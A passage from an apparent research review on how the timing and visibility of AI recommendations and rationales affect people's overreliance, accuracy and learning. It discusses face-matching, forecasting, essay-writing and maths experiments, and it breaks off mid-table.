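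With on-demand display, she must also decide whether to open the rationale before she has seen it. She may leave it closed because she expects a dense paragraph, when it is a single line she could check at a glance. If the button also hides the recommendation, as it did in the nutrition experiment, pressing it gives her an answer she didn't have, which may be worth the click even if she never reads the reasons.

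With answer-first display, by contrast, she knows whether the AI agrees with her before she decides whether to check. If it agrees, checking might have a 2% chance of correcting her answer, worth 0.2 cents. If it disagrees, the chance might be 20%, worth 2 cents. If checking costs 0.9 cents, she would read the rationale only after a disagreement. This matches the habit Spillner and colleagues observed.

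An imposed wait adds the same delay whether people then check the rationale or accept the AI's answer, so it shouldn't affect which they choose. It could still help if they use the time to study the case. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing designs work by making it more burdensome to rely on the AI, but a wait makes the alternatives more burdensome too.

### What the inequality leaves out

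Under the inequality, an unread rationale has no effect. But a rationale may persuade people who only skim it, which could explain why showing the reasoning raised agreement in Chen and colleagues' hiring task.

If this happens, showing the rationale has a drawback that the inequality leaves out. Suppose 100 people see a wrong recommendation. When the rationale is visible, 20 people who would otherwise have accepted the recommendation check the rationale, and 10 of them find the error. But if the rationale also persuades 10 of the other 80 to accept a recommendation they would have rejected, the total number of errors is the same as if it had been hidden, and everyone has had more to read.

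The model also assumes that each person works alone. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who influence each other's habits. In the simulation, making verification easier did not by itself prevent collective overreliance, because people still copied colleagues who used the AI without checking. Making verification visible to others, or weakening the influence of unverified use, did prevent it. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest why an explanation that is easier to check might reduce overreliance less in an office than in an online experiment.

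### Typing a code to see the advice

There is little direct evidence on how people respond when information takes more effort to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence for an AI's fact-checking verdicts one click away. They reasoned that links to outside pages discourage people from looking, citing an earlier study in which people opened a source only 22–28% of the time. Their 208 participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, but all of them had the same easy access to it, so the study can't show how much that mattered. Participants used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation, which suggests that a visible rationale can replace checking.

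In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) made a "personal AI" progressively harder to consult. Their 69 participants played a city manager making forecasts, such as how many people would apply for a municipal grant. They gave a first forecast, saw a recommendation from an "enterprise AI", and could then consult the personal AI before giving a final forecast. To see the personal AI's recommendation, they had to type a code before time ran out.

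| Code and time limit | Rounds in which people tried | Rounds in which the advice appeared | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters, 10 seconds | 53.6% | 50.7% | 95% |
| 6 characters, 10 seconds | 49.3% | 43.5% | 88% |
| 8 characters, 10 seconds | 45.7% | 39.9% | 87% |
| 10 characters, 10 seconds | 42.8% | 29.7% | 69% |
| 10 characters, 8 seconds | 42.0% | 19.6% | 47% |

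The advice appeared less than half as often with the hardest code as with the easiest, mostly because people failed to enter the code in time. If 95% of attempts had still succeeded, the advice would have appeared in about 40% of the final rounds, so only about a third of the drop came from people trying less often. The distinction matters because the cost-benefit model is about whether people think access is worth the effort, not whether they can type quickly enough.

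Even the four-character code deterred people from viewing the advice in almost half of the rounds. They would probably have made some use of the advice if it had appeared automatically. In earlier rounds that displayed both AIs' recommendations automatically, participants on average gave the personal AI's recommendation about 28% of the weight in their final forecast.

People also differed greatly in how willing they were to make the effort. Over the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and three obtained it every time. In the two rounds with the four-character code, 28 people never saw the advice, 12 saw it once and 29 saw it twice. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it each time, about 34 people would have seen it once. An extra step that one person barely notices may therefore stop another from looking at the advice.

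The decline in attempts may have had causes other than the longer codes. Everyone saw the conditions in the same order, with different forecasting tasks in each, so people may have tried less because they were tired or because the tasks had changed. They also learned the correct figure after every round, and some may have decided that the personal AI wasn't worth consulting.

The code revealed a numerical recommendation without reasons. This recommendation was a second opinion, because the enterprise AI's was already visible. People might make less effort to open the reasons for an answer they can already see, because the reasons don't give them another forecast, or more effort if the answer surprises them. To measure how the effort required affects whether people open a rationale, an experimenter would have to leave the recommendation on screen and put only the reasons behind the code.

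## The face-matching experiments: advice and ratings on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, one of which came close to hiding only the AI's reasons. In that experiment, the AI's recommendation stayed on screen and people could press a key to see more about it, though the extra information was only a number. They pressed the key in about one case in eight. In the other two experiments, the researchers hid the recommendation itself until people asked for it or gave an answer that contradicted it. None of these designs significantly changed overall accuracy compared with showing everything at once.

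### Real mistakes, but few of them

Participants looked at photographs of two faces and decided whether they showed the same person, as a border officer does when checking a passport. Half the pairs matched. The AI's recommendation, "match" or "mismatch", came from Facenet, an openly available face recognition model. Its errors were real, unlike those in the nutrition and maze experiments, which were planted in simulated systems.

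The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs, making three mistakes in every block of 40. Participants lived in Germany and took part online. They knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often, and they got no feedback. The top tenth of participants earned a bonus. Everyone used all the displays in their experiment, and the researchers rotated the pairs so that each pair appeared with every display, which makes comparisons between whole displays fair.

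| Experiment | Participants | Visible from the start | Held back | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 80 | Faces | Recommendation | On request |
| 1b | 77 | Faces and recommendation | Similarity rating | On request |
| 2 | 86 | Faces | Recommendation | After a first answer that contradicted it |

In each experiment, another display showed the same information from the start. Experiment 2 also had a display without AI.

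Because the experiments kept the model's real accuracy, there were few chances to observe overreliance. In Experiments 1a and 1b, the AI got only 12 of the 160 pairs wrong, and each person saw six wrong recommendations per display. In Experiment 2, each person saw three per display, drawn from nine pairs in all. The findings about wrong advice therefore depend on a small number of face pairs.

### Asking for the recommendation

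In Experiment 1a, people asked for the recommendation on 26.5% of pairs. The paper reports its main results as odds ratios. The table below converts them into approximate accuracy for a typical participant on a typical pair.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice visible from the start | 96% | 70% |
| Advice on request, all pairs | 95% | 77% |
| Advice on request, pairs where people asked | 97% | 62% |
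| Advice on request, pairs where they didn't ask | 94% | 81% |

When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with advice on request than with advice always visible, a barely significant difference (p = .049). When the AI was wrong, they seem to have done better with advice on request, but not significantly.

If the estimates are taken at face value, the keypress lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. According to the break-even formula, these effects cancel out when the AI is right about 91% of the time. This AI was right 92.5% of the time, so the keypress made little difference to overall accuracy. The nutrition experiment could not provide such an estimate because it pooled its on-demand design with two others.

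The gain came entirely from cases in which people never saw the advice. When they asked for it and it was wrong, they did no better than people who saw it from the start, and perhaps worse. Requiring a keypress seems to have helped because people didn't see wrong recommendations when they felt able to decide alone. But they also missed correct recommendations that would have corrected their own mistakes.

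People agreed with the advice more often when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask when they are undecided, and so tend to accept the answer. They say people agreed more with requested advice whether it was right or wrong, but their evidence comes mainly from right advice.

### Asking for a rating

In Experiment 1b, everyone saw "match" or "mismatch" for every pair. One display also included a similarity rating, and the other showed the rating only if people pressed a key.

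The similarity rating works more like a confidence score than a rationale. Facenet calculates a distance between two faces, and the researchers subtracted this from 1, so a distance of 0.75 became a similarity of 25%. Any pair above 60% counted as a match. Someone who sees "mismatch" and 25% learns that the pair was far below the threshold, while 58% would mean that it was just below. The rating doesn't identify any facial feature that a person could check in the photographs.

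People asked for the rating on 12.6% of pairs, about half as often as people in Experiment 1a asked for the recommendation. This fits the cost-benefit model from the maze experiments, because the same keypress revealed less. They asked more often when the AI was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). They may have noticed that something was wrong, or the AI may have failed on pairs that people also find hard.

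Overall accuracy again did not differ significantly between the displays. But people who asked for a rating were less likely to follow the recommendation. When the AI was right, their odds of a correct answer were 30% lower than when the rating was always visible. Kokje and colleagues think people ask for a rating when they are sceptical of the recommendation, and that seeing it does not remove their doubt.

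They also conclude that showing ratings on request reduced overreliance, but the evidence is thin. On average, people rejected wrong advice most often when they had asked for the rating. The difference was not significant, and people asked for a rating on only about 92 of the pairs the AI got wrong.

The advantage also disappears in the paper's statistical model, which accounts for some pairs being harder than others. In that model, the odds of rejecting wrong advice after a request were about 0.92 times the odds when the rating was always visible. This estimate is very imprecise, but it does not suggest a benefit. The higher average may just reflect which pairs people asked about.

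Kokje and colleagues go further and call the ratings detrimental, because people who asked for ratings in Experiment 1b did worse than people in Experiment 1a, especially when the people in 1a had asked for advice. But the two experiments had different participants, with different reasons for asking. Someone who asks for a rating may already suspect that the recommendation is wrong, while someone who asks for advice hasn't seen a recommendation yet.

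### How self-selection can produce both patterns

People followed advice more when they had asked for it and less when they had asked for a rating. Both patterns could appear even if asking had no effect on whether anyone followed the advice.

In a hypothetical example, a participant judges 100 pairs of faces, and the AI is right about all of them. She treats any advice she sees the same way, whether or not she had to press a key to see it. If the recommendation is hidden, she asks for it on the 20 pairs she is unsure about. When she can see the recommendation and only the rating is hidden, she asks for the rating on the 20 pairs where she doubts the recommendation.

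| What she asks for | Advice followed on those 20 pairs | Advice followed on the other 80 | Share followed, everything visible | Share followed, when she asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 19 | 68 | 87% | 95% |
| Rating | 12 | 76 | 88% | 60% |

When the advice and ratings are always visible, a participant's rate of agreement with the AI is an average over all 100 pairs of faces, but when she has to press a key to see them, the rate after a request covers only the 20 pairs she asked about. This difference makes her seem to trust advice more when she requests it and to become sceptical after requesting a rating, although her behaviour hasn't changed.

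Kokje and colleagues' statistical model can't fully correct for this. It adjusts for how hard each pair is in general and how good each person is at the task, but not for one person's doubt about a particular pair. That doubt probably prompts most requests.

The problem affects their most interesting claim about timing. They suggest that a rating shown immediately makes people trust advice they would otherwise have doubted, while one shown later doesn't reverse their doubts. If so, people should have followed correct advice more often when the rating was always visible, but overall the two displays did not differ significantly on this.

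However, this is weak evidence against the claim, because people asked for the rating on only about one pair in eight. A five-point effect on those pairs would have changed the overall figure by about 0.6 points.

Researchers could isolate the effect of seeing a rating by letting people ask for it as before but granting only a random half of the requests. People whose requests were granted would then be comparable with people whose requests were refused. Testing the effect of timing would also require measuring doubt in both displays, for instance by asking participants how sure they were about each pair before any rating appeared.

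### Advice only after a disagreement

In Experiment 2, one display showed the AI's recommendation only if it contradicted the person's answer. People first judged each pair of faces on their own, and if the recommendation appeared, they could change their answer. In another display, the recommendation appeared with the faces, and in a third there was no AI.

Participants knew the rule and there were only two possible answers, so someone who answered "match" and saw nothing could infer that the AI agreed. The design was therefore close to the ordinary one in which people answer first and then see the AI's recommendation without a rationale.

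It also recorded a first answer, unlike the first two experiments, which measured agreement with the AI. Raees and Papangelis's review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

People were more accurate with either form of advice than without AI, and the two forms did not differ significantly from each other. The percentages in the paper can be converted back into counts of decisions. For advice after a disagreement, there were 3,440:

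| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer agreed with the AI, nothing appeared | 2,844 correct | 66 incorrect |
| First answer contradicted the AI, person kept it | 138 incorrect | 161 correct |
| First answer contradicted the AI, person switched | 200 correct | 31 incorrect |
| Total | 3,182 | 258 |

First answers were 88.3% accurate and final answers 93.17%. This was the only display in the three experiments where people did better on average than the AI alone. The margin was just 23 decisions, though, so it could easily be due to chance.

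When the AI contradicted their first answer, people switched 43.58% of the time. They switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. They were much better at telling right advice from wrong than Spillner and colleagues' participants, who predicted which students would graduate. One reason may be that the AI often failed on pairs that people could judge for themselves. People's first answers were right on 74% of the pairs the AI got wrong.

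Participants also rated their confidence after each contradiction. Compared with when they made a mistake, they were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they accepted right advice. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign of scepticism towards the AI. But people who have just switched have good reason to be unsure, because they have decided that their first answer was wrong. The researchers did not measure confidence with the other displays, so it isn't clear whether the timing affected it.

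### Less overreliance, or more?

Kokje and colleagues report that people followed advice less when it appeared only after a contradiction. They conclude from the three experiments that holding advice back can reduce overreliance but increases underreliance. However, the full counts from Experiment 2 suggest the opposite.

The lower rate of following advice is mostly a product of the design. If advice appears only when people disagree with it, every easy agreement drops out of the calculation. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the AI was higher, not lower, once they counted the cases in which nothing appeared. Including those cases gives these results:

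| | Advice visible from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answer wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both differences were significant in the paper's statistical model.

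The break-even rule therefore works in reverse. Waiting for a disagreement raised accuracy by 1.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 9.3 points when it was wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that is right more than about 85% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by half a point. But the changes might differ with an AI of different accuracy. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2023 face-matching study by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance on an algorithm according to its accuracy, even when nobody told them how accurate it was.

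It is not clear why people made fewer mistakes when the AI was right. They may have looked at the faces again when the AI contradicted their first answer, whereas people who saw the advice from the start answered only once. A useful control would be to ask people to reconsider some of their answers without showing them the AI's advice.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

If advice is shown only after a disagreement, it can't correct mistakes that the person and the AI share, because no advice appears. They made the same mistake in 66 decisions (1.92% of the total), more than twice the 31 decisions in which people abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice.

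People and the AI were wrong on the same pairs more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. People's first answers were wrong on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, but on only 11% of the rest. If people had been equally accurate on both sets of pairs, there would have been about 27 shared mistakes.

Kokje and colleagues blame the shared mistakes for the poor results when the AI was wrong. When they exclude these cases, showing advice only after a disagreement works better than showing it from the start. But this removes mistakes only from the group that saw advice after a disagreement. People who saw it from the start judged the same pairs and would presumably have made about as many mistakes without it, and those mistakes are still counted in their total.

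The counts suggest instead that the extra errors came from the advice people saw, although going without advice did leave their own mistakes uncorrected. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice from the start gave 73 incorrect answers. People who judged first gave 66 incorrect answers before any advice appeared, then switched to an incorrect answer 31 times after seeing it, for a total of 97. Those 31 switches more than account for the difference of 24.

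Showing the AI's answer when it agreed with the person would probably not have helped much, because a message reading "match" would only have reassured someone who had wrongly answered "match". An explanation might have helped if it had pointed to a feature that clearly differed between the faces. Hiding the AI's output after an agreement therefore does little harm when the output is only a recommendation, but could do more when it includes reasons that people can check. A second person could also catch some of the mistakes that the first person and the AI both made by checking a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

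If officers were alerted only when they disagreed with the AI, an impostor accepted by both would pass through the border without any warning. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk work such as passport control, where some extra scepticism is useful. They also say that rejecting correct advice is the bigger concern when an algorithm is far more accurate than people, as face-matching algorithms tend to be. Passport control fits both descriptions, so the two recommendations conflict. Alerting officers only to disagreements seems a poor way to make them more sceptical, since people in the experiment shared more of the AI's mistakes under this method.

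The participants were not professionals, and people who check faces every day might respond differently. Kokje and colleagues cite evidence that regular practice does not make people better at matching faces, but officers may still learn when to trust a particular system.

### Asking for an explanation in words

*Navigating Transparency* (Papenkordt, 2024) let people ask for something closer to a rationale. Papenkordt's dissertation, *Teaming with AI* (2025), describes the experiment. Its 151 participants completed ten difficult classification tasks with an AI's advice and could earn money for doing well. One group could request an explanation in words. The other group could too, but also saw a figure for the AI's certainty from the start. In the fourth task, the AI's advice was wrong by design.

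Papenkordt compared both groups with participants from an earlier experiment, in which 441 people did the same tasks. Some automatically saw an explanation in words, a certainty figure or both. Others had the AI's advice without an explanation, or no AI.

About half the people in each new group never asked for an explanation during the ten tasks. The perceived difficulty of a task and the AI's certainty affected how often people asked, but less than Papenkordt expected. He thinks many people relied on rules of thumb instead of working out when an explanation would be worth the effort.

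People who asked for explanations relied on the AI more, and about as much as people who saw them automatically. They also took longer to decide but were not consistently better at spotting the AI's mistake. Papenkordt treats the extra time as a sign of analytical thinking, though participants must have spent some of it reading the explanations.

The design limits what these comparisons can show. Papenkordt randomly assigned new participants to the two new groups, but the people who saw explanations automatically came from the earlier experiment. Each person also received only one piece of deliberately wrong advice, so there were at most 151 chances to observe overreliance in the new groups. Finally, participants chose whether to ask for explanations, so those who asked may have differed from those who did not.

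These results seem to conflict with Experiment 1b, in which people relied on the AI less after asking for a rating. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papenkordt's explanations gave reasons, whereas their own rating was a single number. Papenkordt's earlier experiment gives some support to this distinction. Explanations in words led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often, while certainty figures tended to help them more in noticing the AI's mistake.

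Self-selection could also explain the difference. Papenkordt compared people who asked with people who didn't, and found that attitudes towards AI affected who asked. Kokje and colleagues compared cases, many of them judged by the same person. If people who like AI ask for more explanations and also follow more advice, they would rely heavily on the AI as a group, even if each of them asked only about the recommendations they doubted most. Both results could then come from the same people, even if neither the explanation nor the rating had any effect.

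### Who asks, and why

In *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cau and Spano (2025) found that people who scored higher on one of their measures, a questionnaire about curiosity and exploration, asked for the AI's help less often. These people were also more confident, so they may have felt less need for help.

The experiment used data on job applicants and compared four kinds of explanation, all available on request. One gave reasons for the AI's answer in the case at hand, and another gave statistics about the data used to train it. A third added the AI's general rules to the case-specific reasons, and the last combined information about the data and the model. Accuracy and overreliance didn't differ significantly between the four kinds, or between people high and low in curiosity or need for cognition. Since every explanation came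 on request, the comparison doesn't establish whether showing them immediately would have been better or worse.

Cau and Spano also found that people who asked for help were less confident, and they suggest that seeking help may undermine self-confidence. It is at least as likely that people asked because they were already unsure, as Kokje and colleagues assume. The finding came from an analysis done after the main tests, and it can't establish whether the lower confidence or the request for help came first.

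Habits of decision-making may matter too. *Passing the Buck to AI* starts from differences in how much information people look for before deciding and whether they tend to leave decisions to others. Someone who likes to gather information may open an explanation to check the AI's answer, while someone who prefers to defer may open it hoping to be told what to do. Both would look the same in a log of clicks, although the explanation might make the first person more critical and the second more compliant.

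One way to separate the motives is to ask people to pay for explanations. *Value of AI Explanations*, an entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry, describes a planned experiment that does this. Participants will predict whether a loan applicant repaid, with help from an AI's prediction, and can bid for a one-line explanation that names the main feature behind a label of high risk. Some will see the explanation before their final prediction, so it can help them earn a bonus. Others will see it only after their prediction is locked, when it can no longer affect their earnings, so their bids can reflect only curiosity or some similar motive.

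Some participants will also have private information that becomes more useful when combined with the explanation. If people bid almost as much for an explanation that arrives too late to use as for one that arrives in time, how often they open a rationale is a poor guide to whether it helps them decide.

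## Early and late access to a chatbot in a critical thinking task

Advice can easily come before or after a single judgement, such as whether two faces match, but writing a reasoned decision from conflicting documents takes many judgements, and a chatbot can influence any of them. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied when people could use a chatbot for such a task. When people had 10 minutes, they wrote better essays with the chatbot available at the start than at the end, but the opposite was true when they had 30 minutes. The experiment varied when people had access to a whole assistant, rather than just to a rationale.

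### Seven documents and one decision

Participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and then had to explain their decision in an essay, using only the seven documents provided. These included a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a leaked company estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

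The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had access to all seven documents. People could ask it for a summary, a fact, a list of arguments or a decision. Of the 393 participants, about half had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. Within each time limit, the researchers randomly assigned people to have the chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all.

Late access is much like an imposed wait, because nobody had to record a decision before the chatbot appeared. But two thirds of the time had passed by then, so most people would have needed to start writing.

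Essays gained a point for each valid argument from a fixed list, each reference to a document and each comment on how trustworthy a source was. They lost a point for each invented claim, writing error or repeated argument. A language model scored the essays. One of the researchers checked 100 participants' essays and agreed with the model about 95% of the time on whether an argument was present.

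An essay can contain arguments that its writer got from the chatbot, so the researchers also tested what people knew after the task. For recall, participants summarised the main idea of as many documents as they could remember, for up to seven points. For evaluation, they rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance on the offer. For comprehension, they judged whether eight statements about the documents were right or wrong. They also rated their own critical thinking.

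### The best time for the chatbot depended on the deadline

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

The early and late groups best isolate the effect of timing, because both had the chatbot for a third of the time and worked alone for the rest. When participants had 10 minutes, the early group's average essay score was twice the late group's, but when they had 30 minutes, the late group scored 1.26 points higher. Overall, the effect of access timing depended significantly on how much time people had (p < .001).

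Early access was also significantly better than late access when people had 10 minutes (p < .01). But neither early nor continuous access was significantly better than no chatbot, so the evidence that a chatbot helps people in a hurry is weaker than the evidence that they should get it early if they use one.

When participants had 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The harm from early access is therefore less well established than the paper's abstract suggests, but a rough calculation from the published averages suggests it is real. The two groups that started with the chatbot averaged 4.6 points, and the two that started alone averaged 5.8. That gap is nearly three times its standard error, but this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

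If the advantage of early access shrank steadily as people got more time, early and late access would have been equally good at about 22 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes on average. Two time limits are too few for a precise estimate, but this one suggests that delaying access to a chatbot may help only when people have at least as much time as they would take without a limit.

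The late group wrote poor essays when given 10 minutes because they had only 3 minutes and 20 seconds to question the chatbot, read its replies and revise their essays. They added an average of 0.68 arguments in that time, and 38% said they made little or no use of the chatbot.

### Anchored by the chatbot, or just reading less?

The early group had as much time alone as the late group (20 minutes, after the chatbot closed), but their essays were little better than those of people who had 10 minutes in total. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's early replies anchored people to particular documents and arguments. Most people in the early group did not leave the decision to the chatbot. When the group had 30 minutes, its most common uses of the chatbot were checking or clarifying facts (35%) and summarising documents (28%).

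Alternatively, people may have read the summaries instead of the documents. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout looked at an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without it. An experimenter could help separate the two explanations by making everyone read all seven documents after the early group lost access. If the early group still wrote worse essays, anchoring would be the more likely cause.

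Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. With 30 minutes instead of 10, essays had 1.80 more such arguments in the late group and 2.10 more in the group without a chatbot, but only 0.28 more in the early group and 0.07 more in the continuous-access group. The researchers take this as a sign that starting with the chatbot limited people's own thinking.

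However, this measure favours people who saw less of the chatbot's output, because an argument doesn't count as a person's own if the chatbot mentioned it first, even if they would have thought of it alone. With 30 minutes, the chatbot showed people with continuous access an average of 6.73 valid arguments, compared with 3.65 in the late group.

### Late access made essays less one-sided

When participants had 30 minutes, late access to the chatbot made essays more balanced than having no chatbot, but did not raise their scores. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness, or "myside bias", as the difference between the numbers of arguments for and against the offer. The late group averaged 3.42, significantly lower than the 4.41 average of the group without a chatbot, although both groups made about five arguments per essay.

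If every argument counted as either for or against the offer, these figures suggest that the late group made an average of about 0.9 arguments for their less favoured side, compared with about 0.4 in the group without a chatbot. So the late group's essays were still heavily one-sided. The early group also had a lower bias score than people without a chatbot (3.79), but its essays included only about 0.4 arguments for the less favoured side. Its score was lower because it made fewer arguments overall.

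Of the 48 people in the late group, 15 made their essays more balanced after the chatbot appeared. One participant, who had already written an essay, asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer. The chatbot listed points on both sides, and the participant added that accepting would bring immediate financial relief.

It is hard to know how much this improved anyone's thinking, because writers scored higher for mentioning an opposing argument whether or not they weighed it. Still, someone who has argued for one side can benefit from a list of points for the other, which is a reason to show a rationale late even when it won't change the decision.

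### Memory suffered, but people didn't rate themselves lower

With 10 minutes, all four groups remembered about two of the seven documents. With 30 minutes, people without a chatbot remembered about three, significantly more than those with continuous access. They also remembered more than the early group, but this difference was only marginally significant (p < .1). The late group remembered more than the early group and less than people without a chatbot, but the difference between early and late access could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that using a chatbot from the start reduces memory than it does that delaying access protects memory.

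Timing had little effect on the other two tests. The main exception was that, with 30 minutes, people with continuous access correctly rated the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without a chatbot. Comprehension scores ranged only from 50% to 59%, and guessing every answer would give about 50%, so this test may have been too hard to detect a difference.

People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups. If early access harms people's essays and memory, they may not notice, so users who decide for themselves when to open a chatbot may not choose the best time.

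### What might apply to rationales

Any of the chatbot's uses, from summarising documents to drafting text, could have caused the results. The task also had no correct decision. Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the results are little evidence of whether people would catch its mistakes.

The result most likely to apply to rationales is that late help is of little use without time to act on it. People would need less time, though, because a short rationale is quicker to use than a conversation. A rationale probably harms memory only when it saves people from reading the evidence. For example, a doctor might read a written summary of a patient's history instead of the history itself, but would still look at an X-ray if the rationale were a shaded area on it.

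In this experiment, delaying access to the chatbot helped people who were building an argument, and other work on open-ended tasks has found a similar benefit. Zhi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which people had more original ideas for creative writing when they could use a language model only in the second half of the task than when they could use it throughout.

### Trying a maths problem before seeing the explanation

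People who use an AI may later have to work without it. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested what people learned from explanations written by GPT-4, which is now several generations old. About 1,200 people practised on school-level maths problems and then solved similar ones without help.

The researchers varied whether participants tried each practice problem before seeing the correct answer or saw the answer first. They also varied whether participants saw only the answer or also an explanation, which was either GPT-4's standard one or one based on instructions to teach simple, memorable methods. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a blog post whose writers acknowledge a vested interest in AI, each participant had two practice problems, a one-minute break and then two test problems.

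People who saw explanations learned more than people who saw only answers. The benefit was largest for those who tried the problems first, but explanations also helped people who saw them before trying. EdTech Evolved reports that, among people who saw explanations, those who tried first were over 10% more accurate on the test than those who saw the answer first.

That figure combines the effects of delaying the answer and delaying the explanation. Trying first also helped people who never saw an explanation, so some of the gain came from attempting the problem before seeing the answer. But explanations helped more among people who tried first, which suggests that the timing of the explanation mattered too.

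People also seem to have learned methods from the explanations. About half of those who saw an explanation used its strategy on the test, while 72% of those who saw only answers guessed or used other strategies.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues showed some people explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These people still learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, though less than those who saw correct explanations. A student can learn a useful method from an explanation that contains an arithmetic error, but the same error can harm a decision that may depend on the final answer, such as whether to approve a loan.

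The test came a minute after practice, so the results don't show what people would remember a week later. The participants were paid online workers answering multiple-choice questions, not students studying for an exam.

### Learning from reasons without an answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that answering before seeing an AI's advice did not help people learn from it. Their three experiments predate ChatGPT and used a simulated AI. Participants judged which of two meals had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre.

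Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with the help being tested, and the third without help. The AI was always right, though the instructions warned that it might be wrong.

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the improvement from the first question to the last, divided by the largest improvement possible. Someone who went from 50% correct to 75% would score 0.5, half of the possible gain. If a participant's score fell, the researchers divided the drop by the starting score instead.

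Each experiment compared one AI design with two kinds of feedback without AI. One showed people only whether their answer was right, and the other also included the explanation. Everyone in an experiment used all three.

| AI design | Participants | Improvement while using the AI | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
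| Recommendation and explanation, immediate | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation, answer-first | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, immediate | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs helped people while they were using them, but people learned no more from a recommendation with an explanation than from hearing "right" or "wrong", whether the AI's advice came before or after their own answer. They learned significantly more when they saw the explanation alone. The effect size was r = 0.23, between the usual benchmarks for small (0.1) and medium (0.3) effects. A repeat of the experiment with new participants gave similar results.

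Gajos and Mamykina think people who saw only the explanation learned from it because they had to use it. Someone who reads that avocados contain a lot of fat still has to look for the avocado and choose a meal, whereas someone who also sees the recommended meal can skip that step. Even this small amount of work may be enough for people to learn from an explanation they would otherwise read passively.

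Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may have reduced overreliance in the earlier nutrition experiment by making people think harder about what they already knew, rather than study the AI's reasons more closely. If so, answering first could protect someone's judgement on the current decision without improving their judgement on later ones.

But late explanations can teach. People who answered and then saw "right" or "wrong" with an explanation learned roughly as much as those who saw the AI's explanation alone. They knew the feedback was correct, whereas people using the AI had to decide whether to believe it. They may also have trusted explanations from human experts more.

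Answering first may have worked better in the maths experiment because people saw the correct answer after trying a problem, so the explanation came with reliable feedback. In most real decisions, a person gets only the AI's recommendation at that point and may not find out for months whether it was right.

The three AI designs were tested in separate experiments with different participants, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each experiment. The designs also differed in where green arrows pointed. In the explanation-only design they pointed to the explanation, which could have drawn more attention to the reasons, while in the other two they pointed to the recommended meal.

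People with a high need for cognition learned more from the explanation alone than people with a low need (0.39 vs. 0.26), although the two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiments can't show whether people who work from an explanation alone are better at catching errors.

### Answering first under a countdown

Time pressure can also change whether short decisions go better with AI advice before or after a person's first answer. Swaroop and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine earned a full point, and one that worked but treated fewer symptoms earned half. The simulated AI's average score was 70%. It gave its recommendation and a short explanation together, either at once or after the person's first answer, so the effect of the explanation's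 timing can't be separated from that of the recommendation's.

In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The last column below shows how often people followed advice that was wrong or second-best.

| Timers | Display | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
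|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Immediate | 77% | 76 | 41% |
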